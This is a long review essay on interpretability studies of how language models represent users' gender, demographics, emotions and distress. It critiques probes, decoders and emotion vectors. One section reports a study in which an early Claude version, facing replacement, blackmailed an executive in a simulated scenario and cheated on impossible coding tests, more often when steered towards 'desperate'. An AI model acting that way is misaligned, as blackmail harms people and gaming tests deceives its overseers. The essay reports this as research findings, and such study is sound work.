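A model can also treat users differently because of how they write, whether or not it infers who they are. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each one twice, once with features that linguists associate with women's writing (such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely") and once without them. Human raters judged that 57 of 60 sampled rewrites kept the original task.

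The four models tested wrote plainer and less formal text in response to the first kind of request, most clearly for emails and job applications. Imitation of the request explained only part of this. In GPT-4's replies, the complexity of the request accounted for at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the answer, and usually much less.

They then added "Sign off as" and a common male or female name to each request. The names had almost no effect on any measure, while the effect of phrasing remained as large as before.

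On Llama-3.2-3B, a probe distinguished the two kinds of phrasing with 98.8% accuracy but identified the gender of the name with only 71.7%. The first result is little evidence that the model represents the user. The rewrites differ in known words, which the researchers could find with simple text searches, so a classifier that used only the words must also score very high. The probe did no better than chance on the token vectors before the first layer, which is odd, because those vectors already differ wherever the words do. Accuracy for names may be low partly because of averaging over all the tokens in a request, of which the name is only one or two.

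Van Koevering and Field also copied activations from one version of a request into the other, and copying in the early layers had the largest effect on the output. Copying so much so early is almost the same as swapping the requests, so this doesn't isolate an inference about gender. Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use phrasing as a proxy for gender. It seems at least as likely that the models treat a casual request as a request for casual prose. To distinguish these explanations, one could train a probe on users who state their gender and check whether its output changes with the phrasing.

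The null result for names doesn't contradict the other studies either. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that GPT-OSS suggested dance and zumba about twice as often to users with female-sounding names. Gender stereotypes are more relevant to the choice of a sport than to the sentence length of a resignation letter. A user model may affect only some replies, so a study needs to measure replies for which the attribute would matter.

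### Real users and the model's own guess

Nearly all of this evidence comes from invented users, but Choi and colleagues at Transluce included real ones. They compared their readings of the model with both the truth about the users and the model's revealed belief about them.

Their tool is a decoder, a copy of the language model that they trained to answer questions about the original's activations. They insert the activations into the decoder's input in place of words, then ask a question such as "What does the model think the user's gender is?" *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the general approach.

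To train the decoder, Choi and colleagues created SynthSys, a dataset covering 80 user attributes. In each example, the system prompt reveals something about the user, such as that they exercise a few times a month, and the user asks a question for which it matters, such as how many calories to eat. They kept only the examples in which the model's answer reflected the attribute, about 79,000 for Llama-3.1-8B. The decoder receives activations only from the user's question. The question's wording doesn't reveal the attribute, so any information the decoder recovers about it must have come through the model's attention to the system prompt. This shows that the model carries the information forward, but the model didn't have to infer anything beyond what the prompt revealed.

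The second dataset, SelfDescribe, requires the model to infer more. Its first-person descriptions hint at gender, country, occupation or religion. In one example, a user starts every day with kimchi stew. Language models wrote these descriptions to be stereotypical, so they have the same problem as the role-played users.

The third test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had reported their gender in a survey. The decoder matched the survey 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the 8B model directly. Both figures are low for an attribute with two common values, though a conversation about credit card debt, for example, may contain few clues. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, and it predicted that belief better than a linear probe trained on the users' true gender. It was therefore better at identifying the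 model's assumption than the user's gender, as one would expect if it reads the model's representation of the user and that representation is often wrong.

That result comes from one attribute, gender, in one model. To find the revealed belief, the team asked the model to write the user's Wikipedia infobox and obituary, and kept the conversations in which both gave the same gender. For other attributes, and for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, they couldn't find questions that didn't strongly bias the answer. They also don't report a wording-only score for PRISM.

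The decoder could also infer the user's gender on its own if the activations let it reconstruct what the user wrote. Because it is a copy of the original model, it would probably make the same mistakes, so its match with revealed belief would be less informative.

The researchers found sets of 8 to 26 neurons linked to France, India and South Korea, and increased their activity. As the model's replies moved towards the chosen country, the decoder's answers did too, even though it had not been trained on such edits. The user's words stayed the same, so the decoder cannot have relied on them alone. This is good evidence that the decoder reads country from the model's internal activity on synthetic descriptions, but weaker evidence that it reads real users' gender the same way.

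Here too, a decoder that took activations from one middle layer read attributes about as well as one that used all layers, but steering through it had much less effect on the replies.

Decoders are more accurate than asking the model, at least for gender. On PRISM, the decoder for Llama-3.1-70B identified the user's gender 47% of the time, compared with 26% when the model was asked an open question and 6% when it was given multiple choice. The low scores for asking suggest that the model often avoided giving a usable answer.

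### Descriptions of activations in words

A decoder answers only the questions someone thinks to ask, and training it requires examples for which the researcher knows the answer. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train a similar assistant to predict the model's behaviour from a small set of learned concepts, so that a reader can see which concepts its answer depends on.

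Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, need neither questions nor labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a paragraph of text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the first copy for text that makes the rebuilding more accurate:

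share of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

A value of 0 means that the second copy does no better than always producing the average activation, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The trained systems reached 0.6–0.8. The formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries and added a penalty that keeps the wording natural.

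The resulting descriptions mention traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, when they can be inferred from the context. In one case, it helped that researchers didn't have to choose a question beforehand. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In a conversation involving suicide and self-harm, it replied in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed that to champagne. They eventually traced the behaviour to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

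The faulty data confirms that the descriptions pointed to a real problem, but it doesn't show whether the model had a belief about the user. Such data could also teach a model to switch languages without forming any belief about who is writing, and the first copy might have been describing this tendency when it mentioned a Russian speaker.

These descriptions also include made-up claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they tend to get the theme right and the details wrong, for instance by mentioning the correct dynasty but naming a king who isn't in the text. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. A description of the dog message that mentioned grief might be right about the theme but wrong about whether the user is grieving.

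### From lasting attributes to passing states

Several of these designs would work for studying distress. A researcher could train a probe on messages such as "I'm fine, but my sister is desperate", where the user's state differs from someone else's, and then apply it to the dog message, in which the user states no feeling. It would also be easy to set a statement against a stereotype by having the user first say that the move is wonderful news and only later mention giving away the dog. If the probe's reading still shifts towards distress, the model is probably applying a stereotype about people who part with their pets.

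Such a stereotype would be harder to check than one about nurses or engineers. Census and employment records show how often a name or job is associated with each gender, but no comparable record shows how people feel when they ask a chatbot for help with a landlord. Emotion labels would also have to come from reports users make close to the moment of writing, whereas PRISM's participants could report their gender once.

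It is a good sign when Llama still represents a user's stated age after six rounds, but a representation of despair that lasts that long may be out of date. Worse, a model could keep representing a user as calm because of their first message while their state deteriorates. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a forum post about Llama-3.2-3B, examines how quickly a model adapts when the user's apparent age changes during a conversation. Such a change is artificial for age but common for mood. The post also reports that the model encoded the user's age but was poor at acknowledging it or acting on it, and that steering towards the correct age group improved both. A model could likewise encode a user's distress but fail to acknowledge it or act on it.

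A reading of "sad" may reflect the reply the model is about to write rather than the user's emotional state, an ambiguity that hardly arises with age or class.

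## Emotion concepts and whose emotion they stand for

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of emotion representations in a chatbot so far, found directions in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts such as "desperate" and "calm". These directions respond to emotional situations even when nobody names the emotion. But it can be ambiguous whose emotion they represent, because they mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the text at hand. During a user's message that may well be the user's emotion, but just before the reply it is mostly the tone of the reply. The study takes no position on whether Claude feels anything.

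### Extracting an emotion vector

To get text with a known emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words and had Claude write short stories in which a character feels one of them. Claude wrote 12 stories for every combination of emotion and topic. The 100 topics include an eviction notice, a cancelled surprise party and a neighbour's fallen tree. The researchers told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances.

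The researchers ran all 205,200 stories back through Claude. At each layer, they

1. averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear;
2. averaged the results over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions;
3. removed directions that also vary in text without any emotion.

In the third step, they recorded activations on neutral dialogues and computed the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They took enough components to account for half of the variation and subtracted the part of the emotion vector that lay along them.

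Suppose an activation has only two numbers. If the "desperate" stories average (5, 3) and all the stories together average (3, 2), the difference is (2, 1). If neutral text varies mainly in the second number, the third step sets that number to zero and leaves (2, 0) as the emotion vector for "desperate". Most of the study's measurements along these vectors come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

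Every emotion appears with every topic, so stories about eviction contribute as much to the "calm" vector as to the "desperate" vector. This makes it much less likely that the vectors only reflect which topics are sad.

Among the 171 vectors, those for similar emotions are close together, such as fear and anxiety or joy and excitement. The main axis of this arrangement correlates with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) at 0.81, and the second axis correlates with ratings of arousal (how intense it is) at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising and expect that much simpler word vectors might give a similar arrangement.

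They were largely right about that. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that hadn't been trained as an assistant, and found correlations of 0.72 and 0.67. Hollowell also built the vectors from the token lookup table alone, before any layer had run. "Afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 means the same direction), and valence correlated at 0.48, but arousal was mostly missing, at 0.18. Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, because its match with the second axis disappeared in earlier layers and with smaller sets of emotions.

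*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma 4 E4B. The correlations for valence were 0.76 and 0.83. The correlation for arousal depended on which model had written the stories. It was at most 0.21 with stories by Apertus and reached 0.45 with stories by Gemma. The valence result therefore holds up well across models, but it is weak evidence that a model understands anyone's situation, because the map partly exists in the lookup table.

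### Situations without emotion words

Better evidence comes from twelve user messages that Sofroniew and colleagues wrote to suggest an emotion without naming it. One user has been unemployed for 18 months, has run out of savings and has just received an eviction notice. Another lost a dog that morning after fourteen years and doesn't know what to do with its things. The researchers measured the emotion vectors at the last token before the reply, and the vector for the intended emotion generally responded most strongly ("desperate" for the eviction, "sad" for the dog). The "loving" vector rose on all twelve, which fits a model about to write something kind.

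Some of these messages nearly name the feeling, as when the user who forgot a birthday says "I feel terrible". Even without such phrases, the vocabulary may reveal the emotion, because desperate people tend to write about debts, lawyers and deadlines.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how well vocabulary alone identifies a story's emotion, which provides a baseline for the emotion vectors. The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written from the same prompt. The method replaced the language model's activations with an average of each story's static word vectors, which ignores context and word order. On topics left out of training, this separated each emotion from the other eleven with an average AUROC of 0.84–0.88. It picked the right emotion out of twelve 41–51% of the time, compared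 with 8% for guessing. Using only the vector for the emotion word, with no training stories, gave an AUROC of 0.75–0.80.

Forbidding the word "desperate" therefore leaves most of the clues in place. Barenholtz had no scores for Claude on these stories, so it is unclear how much of the headroom Claude's activations would cover.

Changing only the dose in a message is a much harder test for word vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with messages such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". In another version, the user says "I feel really great right now", reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, and asks for help getting more. The early layers showed no systematic difference between the two doses. In the late layers, the "terrified" reading was clearly higher for 8,000 mg, a life-threatening amount, and the difference was largest just before the reply. An average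 of word vectors can barely distinguish the two messages, and Barenholtz agrees that the word-vector baseline cannot address this kind of test. This result is the study's best evidence that the emotion vectors reflect an interpretation of the situation.

The example also shows that these readings may not measure the user's feelings. The user feels great, yet the "terrified" reading rises even on the user's own words. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation, not as the user's expressed emotion. Such a reading could help protect a cheerful person in danger, but it is wrong as a measure of how that person feels. Similarly, a raised "sad" reading on the dog message might only mean that giving away a dog is sad.

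### Detecting emotion and naming it

The texts in earlier studies, including the personal accounts that Tak and colleagues used, often state the feeling outright. A probe that detects sadness in "I was devastated" may be responding only to the word "devastated". To address this keyword confound, Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, used 96 short scenes that contain no emotion words, sentiment phrases or descriptions of inner states. In one of them, a kitchen table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a man's photo stands beside a small urn. The scenes cover eight emotions, each in three subject areas, and Keeman matched them with 96 neutral scenes.

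Keeman distinguishes a model's ability to detect that a text is emotional (affect reception) from its ability to identify which emotion the text conveys (emotion categorization). Probes on six models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, separated emotional from neutral scenes with an AUROC of 1.000. When the probes had to identify which of eight emotions a scene conveyed, the AUROC was lower for scenes without emotion keywords than for texts that named the emotion, by 4.6–6.7% on the smallest models and 1.1–1.9% on the larger ones. Keeman also copied activations from texts with keywords into the model as it processed scenes without them. This improved the model's naming of the emotion even when the two texts conveyed different emotions, so the copied activations seem to have carried a general signal that the text was emotional.

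Keeman concludes that the models detect emotional meaning and not keywords. Their perfect score on scenes without keywords does rule out keyword detection, but the models could still be relying on other words that suggest an emotion. To show that the scenes had no lexical clues, Keeman checked them against lists of emotion and sentiment words. "Urn" is on no such list, but static word vectors place it near "funeral" and "ashes". When Barenholtz removed every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym of one from a large collection of human-written comments, the word-vector method lost only about one point of AUROC.

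Keeman checked one other explanation, that the emotional scenes were simply more vivid. The probe gave neutral stories with equally rich sensory detail an average score of 0.04, against 0.999 for the emotional scenes. But the prompts also asked the models to classify the emotion, so the result provides little evidence about what a model represents when a user only asks for a letter to a landlord.

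The distinction between detecting an emotion and naming it still matters for anyone who wants to detect distress. The eight emotions in Keeman's scenes included joy and admiration as well as grief and terror, so a probe for affect reception, though almost perfect at detecting emotion, could not tell a user in trouble from a happy one.

### Where emotion appears across layers

The studies differ on which layer's activations to read. In ten models, Tak and colleagues found that a probe for the writer's emotion improved only until about the middle layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, it stopped improving at layer 10. Patching activations from one account into another had no effect in the early layers, but from about the same depth it usually transferred the emotion. In a separate test with a grammatical task, the final layers mattered most, so the middle layers don't matter most for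 every task.

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, trained probes on about 400,000 Reddit comments, some rewritten or invented by a language model, each labelled with one of six emotions or "neutral". A quarter of the way through the model, the probes were already 64% accurate on Qwen3-4B and 74% accurate on Llama 3.2 3B. Before the first layer they were at chance (14%), but this doesn't measure how well wording alone predicts emotion, because the probes read only the last token's vector, which at that stage contains nothing about the rest of the comment.

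| Study | What it measured | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Tak and colleagues | The emotion that a writer reported | Levels off around the middle |
| Zhang and Zhong | Seven emotion labels | Strong after a quarter of the layers, highest at half (Llama) or later (Qwen) |
| Keeman | Emotional or neutral | Early layers |
| Keeman | Which of eight emotions | Middle to late layers |
| Hollowell | The map of 171 emotions | Settles at layers 22–26 of 46 |
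| Van der Ben and colleagues | Match between the main axis and valence | Second half of Apertus; before the halfway point in Gemma 4, then fades |

Much of the disagreement about layers comes from measuring different things. In Gemma 4, for example, the overall map of emotions stayed fairly similar from layer to layer even after its main axis stopped matching valence, so the information was probably still there. "The middle layers" is a fair summary for naming an emotion, but building a detector for a new model on that basis without testing the other layers would be a mistake.

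Sofroniew and colleagues found that when a user writes about *not* feeling an emotion, Claude's early layers respond to the emotion word almost as if the user did feel it, and only the later layers cancel the response. In another test, a user says that a ten-year marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good", then describes plans for an anniversary party in identical words. On the sentence about the party, the early layers showed almost no difference between the two versions, but the late layers did, and the "happy" reading just before the reply was much higher in the good version. A detector that reads the early layers could therefore mistake "I'm not feeling desperate, just tired" for desperation.

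### The end of the message and the start of the reply

To separate the user's emotion from the tone of Claude's reply, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages for which the two should differ. In one, a user has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure they're nothing. In another, a user is angry about a useless answer. Each message ends by asking what Claude thinks.

The researchers compared readings at the punctuation near the end of the user's message with readings at the last token before the reply, and found that the two barely correlated (r = 0.11). The reading for "loving" rose sharply between the two points on every message, including the angry one. They then had Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over those tokens. These averages correlated more strongly with the readings just before the reply (r = 0.87) than with those near the end of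 the user's message (r = 0.59).

Some of that advantage is expected, since the last token before the reply is closer to it. The test also used only eight messages, all chosen because the user's emotion and the reply's should differ, so 0.11 doesn't estimate how the two points relate in ordinary conversation. But the result undermines the common practice of reading activations at the last token. For emotion in Claude, that token mainly reflects how the reply will sound, so a detector that reads "calm" there may be detecting the tone of the reply even though the user is panicking.

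The same thing happens in a longer transcript, where an overexcited user writes a message full of exclamation marks and Claude answers warmly but with more restraint. The "happy" concept is active for both of them, but "calm" is nearly absent from the user's message and appears at the start of Claude's reply. In another transcript, "afraid" becomes more active while Claude reasons about a user who writes incoherently, though this seems to reflect concern about the user.

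A reading from a single token can also be misleading. When Hollowell ran Gemma's vectors over 47,274 documents, the strongest reading for 90 of the 171 emotions fell on a number, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word such as "the". Many of the top passages for "desperate" had no relevant emotional content, including one from a patent for a combustion engine. The vectors were much better at identifying emotional passages than emotional words. Averaging a reading over the user's message would therefore be safer than reacting to its peak.

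### Present speaker and other speaker

Choosing the right token doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model must keep track of both parties throughout a conversation. To see how Claude does this, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, and gave each of them an emotion at random. An excited person might be talking to a melancholy assistant. They then computed four sets of emotion vectors, which turned out to be of two kinds:

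| | The person's emotion | The assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from the person's turns | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Activations from the assistant's turns | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two sets of present-speaker vectors were very similar to each other, and so were the two sets of other-speaker vectors. But the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal, so a strong reading along one is almost no help in predicting the reading along the other.

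When Sofroniew and colleagues replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2", the same two kinds of vector appeared. Claude seems to track whether an emotion belongs to the current speaker or the other speaker, more than whether it belongs to the user or the assistant. The same direction represents the user's sadness while the user is writing and Claude's own sad tone when Claude replies. The researchers found no direction reserved for either the user or the assistant, but they can't rule one out.

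The original vectors from the stories resemble the present-speaker vectors, so someone who ran them over a whole conversation and called the result "the user's emotion" would be measuring the assistant's emotion for about half of it. The other-speaker vectors would be a better choice during the assistant's reply, but they seem to include some of the present speaker's likely reaction. A reading for the user's fear may therefore include some of the assistant's urge to reassure.

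These findings could be explained about as well without assuming that the model represents anyone's state of mind. In the dialogues, both parties show their assigned emotions in what they write, so a present-speaker vector might stand for the emotion in the words being written now, and an other-speaker vector for the emotion in the words being answered. A dialogue in which one party's words and feelings differ would help to show whether the vectors represent the party's feelings or only the emotion in the words.

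An emotion reading may also concern a third person. Sofroniew and colleagues used 16 short texts that each gave two people different emotions and then mentioned both people again. When a word like "her" referred back to a calm friend, the reading for "calm" rose in the later layers and the one for the other person's emotion stayed low. So Claude can attach an emotion to the right person, at least when the text has just stated it. In the dog message, a reading at "sister" could therefore concern the sister, who may be delighted with the dog.

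The replications by Hollowell and by van der Ben and colleagues cover the map of emotions but not the speaker vectors. The speaker vectors matter most for users, but the evidence for them seems to come from Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone.

### The search for a lasting emotional state

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction in Claude's activations that represents a speaker's emotion at every token, even when the emotion isn't relevant at that moment, much as a person who gets terrible news stays sad while talking about the weather. They generated dialogues in which an introduction described a character's emotional state, which the character's words then might or might not express. They pooled these dialogues, trained a single logistic probe to pick one emotion out of 15, and tested it on a held-out 10%.

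| What the character does | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides the emotion | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Talks about other people | 83% |

The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues, even though these results were above the 6.7% expected from guessing. When they ran the probe over a large collection of ordinary documents, the readings were very weak, and the passages with the strongest readings contained little recognisable emotion.

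The accuracies give some reason to doubt that the probe detected emotion. It did better when the character was hiding the emotion or talking about someone else than when the character expressed it, which should have been the easiest case. The introduction had also described the emotion, so a good score didn't require inferring a hidden feeling. The probe did worst on the neutral topic, the condition most like a request for a note to a landlord.

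In their search, Sofroniew and colleagues also found a representation of "deflected" emotion, which may be more useful. It responds when a character doesn't show an emotion that the situation would normally provoke, for example by staying outwardly calm when one might expect anger. If the finding holds up, it could be relevant to users who play down how bad things are.

### How attention could recover the user's state

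A transformer doesn't need to keep an emotion active in order to use it later. For each token it processes, an attention head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far. The better the match, the larger the weight on that token's value, and the result is a weighted sum:

attention output = w₁·value₁ + w₂·value₂ + … + wₙ·valueₙ

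The weights are positive and add up to 1. The keys and values of earlier tokens remain available as long as those tokens are in the model's context window.

Suppose a user writes, "I've hardly slept since the funeral", and then asks for a spreadsheet formula. The formula depends on column names, so the word "funeral" may get almost no attention weight, and the activations may show no grief. If the user next asks whether to go to a party that night, the new query may match the key for "funeral". Its value then flows into the current activation, and a reading for sadness could reappear, because the key and value remained available while grief was inactive.

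The test with two people shows this kind of recall over a short distance, since the calm friend's emotion returned only when the text mentioned her again. Tak and colleagues suggest that attention in a few middle layers gathers emotional information from earlier words. In Llama 3.2 1B, attention from the last token focused mainly on syntax in the early layers and on emotionally important words from layer 9. Copying only the attention output from one text to another transferred the emotion in layers 9–11, but not in the final layers. Their texts were short accounts of a single event, so the results don't show how well such recall works across a long conversation.

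A detector may give a neutral reading at the current token only because the user's despair isn't relevant to the next few words, so a neutral reading doesn't mean the model has stopped representing that despair.

### A signal that lasts for hundreds of tokens

Zhang and Zhong describe emotional signals in language models as persistent, which seems to contradict what Sofroniew and colleagues found. Zhang and Zhong looked for the emotion of the user's original message in activations up to 400 tokens into the model's reply. The signal weakened with distance but remained detectable for hundreds of tokens.

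The two results hardly conflict. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find a single direction that stays active at every token, while Zhang and Zhong showed that a trained classifier can still recover the earlier emotion from the model's activations. The reply is an obvious source of that information, because an answer to a grieving user will contain words like "sorry" and "loss", which a classifier can use to infer the user's emotion. Even in Claude, the emotion reading at the end of the user's message had a correlation of 0.59 with the emotion of the reply. Attention could also retrieve the user's emotion repeatedly during the reply. And if other models have anything like Claude's other-speaker vectors, the user's emotion would be available during the reply, but in a different direction from the one active during the user's message.

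Researchers could test how much of the emotional information comes from the reply's wording by inserting the same bland reply after messages expressing different emotions. If a probe halfway through that reply could still recover the user's emotion, the information must have come from the user's message. The test wouldn't show whether the model had stored that information continuously or kept looking it up.

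Zhang and Zhong's probes have other limitations. A language model supplied the labels, so they reflect its judgement of each comment rather than what the writer felt. The probes were also small neural networks, which tend to be less selective than linear probes. Probing beat asking the model directly by 21 points for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B (72% against 51%), but by only two points for Qwen3-8B (81% against 79%). For short comments with a recognisable emotion, then, asking a larger model works nearly as well as probing it.

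### What the vectors control

Sofroniew and colleagues also showed that the emotion vectors influence behaviour. In one simulated scenario, Claude is an email assistant that is about to be replaced, and it discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when they suppressed "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they added it.

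Steering may affect behaviour simply by making certain words more likely. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal of this kind, called lexical mediation, for how arousal affects refusals. Under this proposal, the words that models use to refuse tend to have low arousal and negative valence, so changing the arousal changes how often those words appear. This can't fully explain Claude's cheating, because in one of the programming tasks, steering towards "desperate" made Claude cheat every time, yet its written reasoning showed no visible sign of desperation.

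Removing emotion directions can have a much smaller effect. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed eight from two small Qwen models that were classifying tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than when they removed random directions that changed the activations by the same amount. On movie reviews, the extra loss was under one point and not statistically significant. Probes that used only the emotion directions were 89–91% accurate on the tweets, so the directions contained plenty of information about sentiment, but the models evidently had other ways to do the task.

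The experiments on Claude also concern its conduct, and provide less evidence about its view of the user. The closest case involves a user who believes that their paintings predict disasters. Normally, Claude gently disagrees and suggests talking to someone about the anxiety. When the emotion concept "loving" is added, it tells the user that the paintings are a "profound gift". When "calm" is suppressed, it says in capital letters that the user must get to a psychiatrist. The assistant's emotional tone affects how it treats someone who may be vulnerable, but its estimate of how the user feels could be the same in all three replies.

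A test of the user model would have to change that estimate without changing the assistant's tone. One could add the other-speaker vector for "desperate" while Claude answers the dog message, then ask the earlier question about the weekend. If the advice changed but the tone stayed as composed as before, that would be good evidence that the vector represents the user's despair rather than Claude's response to it.

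## Whether internal readings track distress

Researchers can read distress from a model's activations more directly by training a probe on messages labelled for distress than by using emotion vectors. What a probe's good score shows depends on who labelled the messages. In the studies so far, the labels came from another language model, people annotating social media posts, clinicians, or the writers themselves through questionnaires. These sources can easily disagree, as writers and readers did about the emotions in social media posts.

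### Labels from another model

*Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (Star, Aquilina and Lin, 2026) used 472 posts from five Reddit communities, including one for fathers and one for non-binary people, to imitate how real users tell a chatbot their story bit by bit. A language model cut each post into fragments of about 23 words, keeping the original wording and order. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B received the fragments one at a time and replied to each as if it were a chat message. Their replies did not affect which fragment came next, so both models received the same story.

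The training data for the distress probes came from other conversations, half from a collection of emotional-support dialogues and half from logs of people using ChatGPT. A "teacher" model labelled the user's overall distress in longer and longer openings of each conversation as none, mild, or moderate and above. Linear probes learned to predict the label from the activation at the last token. The average of the three best layers had a macro-F1 of about 0.76 on Llama and 0.70 on OLMo.

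The probes were much better at recognising "none" (an F1 of about 0.93) than "mild" (0.61). We would expect this gap if much of their success came from telling the two collections apart. Most requests to ChatGPT presumably have little to do with distress, so word counts could probably pick out many of the "none" cases. Star and colleagues don't compare the probes with a classifier that uses only the wording. They also don't mention keeping all the openings of one conversation on the same side of the split, and if they didn't do this, the scores are somewhat too high.

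The researchers want the probes to show how the model itself sees the user, and argue that such probes needn't agree with human judges. That is reasonable, but the labels came from an unnamed teacher model. If the teacher wasn't Llama, the probes only show that Llama's activations contain enough information to predict another model's judgement. To find out what Llama assumes, you would have to question Llama itself, as the Transluce researchers did for gender.

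Human readers had also rated the posts for distress, and the probe for Llama tended to give higher ratings than they did. On fragments of posts that people had rated as not distressed, it read "none" only 17.6% of the time and "mild" 55.4% of the time. Over all fragments, it matched the human rating 56.8% of the time. Star and colleagues take this as a sign that the model overestimates distress, but the error could just as well come from the probe. The probe learned "none" largely from ordinary ChatGPT requests, and even a calm post about parenting looks more like a support dialogue than a request to fix code. The comparison is also a little unfair because people rated whole posts, while the probe rated parts of them.

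Another language model then sorted the replies by the kinds of support they gave. "Teaching" means giving facts or explaining a skill, and "validation" means telling users that their views or feelings are reasonable. The table shows how the replies changed as estimated distress went from "none" to "moderate and above".

| Kind of support | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 35.8% to 8.3% of replies | Down 6.8 points |
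| Validation | 28.4% to 59.4% of replies | No significant change |
| Empathy | Up 24.8 points | Up 11.2 points |
| Sympathy | No significant change | Up 16.3 points |
| Advice | No significant change | Down 11.8 points |

The fall in teaching is the best supported of these results. Star and colleagues emphasise that it appears in both models, but OLMo rarely teaches (4.3% of replies), and its fall was no longer significant in an analysis that allowed for the similarity of replies within one conversation. Llama's fall remained significant in that analysis, though there were few replies at the "none" end of the scale. The rise in validation appeared only in Llama, and it depends on a label on which two human annotators barely agreed (a kappa of 0.16).

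These findings are correlational. The researchers recorded the probe's readings but never changed the activations, so it is unknown whether the model's replies depended on what the probe was reading. The correlation could also reflect what people ask for, since people who ask how something works tend to get an explanation and probably also sound calmer than people who confide their troubles. The subject matters too, as nine of the twelve kinds of support varied between communities, and community differences remained after adjusting for estimated distress.

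In Claude, the activations just before the reply mostly reflected the tone of that reply. If Llama works the same way, the probe, which reads the last token, may partly detect that a soothing reply is coming. "Estimated distress" would then correlate with soothing replies almost by definition.

One transcript fits this suspicion fairly well. A sixteen-year-old asks for help and calls himself stupid, and the reading is "moderate and above". It drops to "mild" when he explains that his girlfriend is pregnant and that he is really stressed, then rises again when he says he wants to be a good husband and father. Llama's replies change along with the reading, from practical after the news of the pregnancy to full of praise after the hopeful message. But a single transcript is weak evidence, and Star and colleagues chose this one to illustrate something else, how praise gradually displaces practical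 help. A better test would be to steer Llama by adding the probe's "moderate" direction while it answers a fixed practical question, and see whether it stops explaining things.

### Labels from people who read the posts

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, used human annotations of single posts, 400 from the X-Sensitive collection and 600 from SH-Detection. Half of the posts in each sample had a self-harm label. The researchers trained linear probes on the last token at every layer of four small models.

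In the table, separation is the distance between the average self-harm post and the average control post, measured along the line that joins them and divided by the typical spread within each group.

| Model | AUROC, X-Sensitive | AUROC, SH-Detection | Separation, X-Sensitive | Separation, SH-Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 2.03 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.26 | 2.06 |
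| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.14 | 2.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 1.18 |

Results depended more on the choice of posts than on the choice of model. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros attribute this to the figurative language in X-Sensitive and the cleaner labels in SH-Detection. But posts with cleaner labels may also have more obvious wording, and there is no comparison with wording alone. An AUROC of 0.97 might be much better than a word count could achieve, or only slightly better.

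The errors on X-Sensitive suggest that the probes rely a good deal on vocabulary. The probes missed self-harm posts that used metaphors, and they falsely flagged mental-health advocacy, posts with content warnings, and descriptions of someone else's crisis. A word count would make the same mistakes. They would be bad mistakes in a chatbot, which could overlook a user who describes their own pain indirectly and flag one who is worried about a friend.

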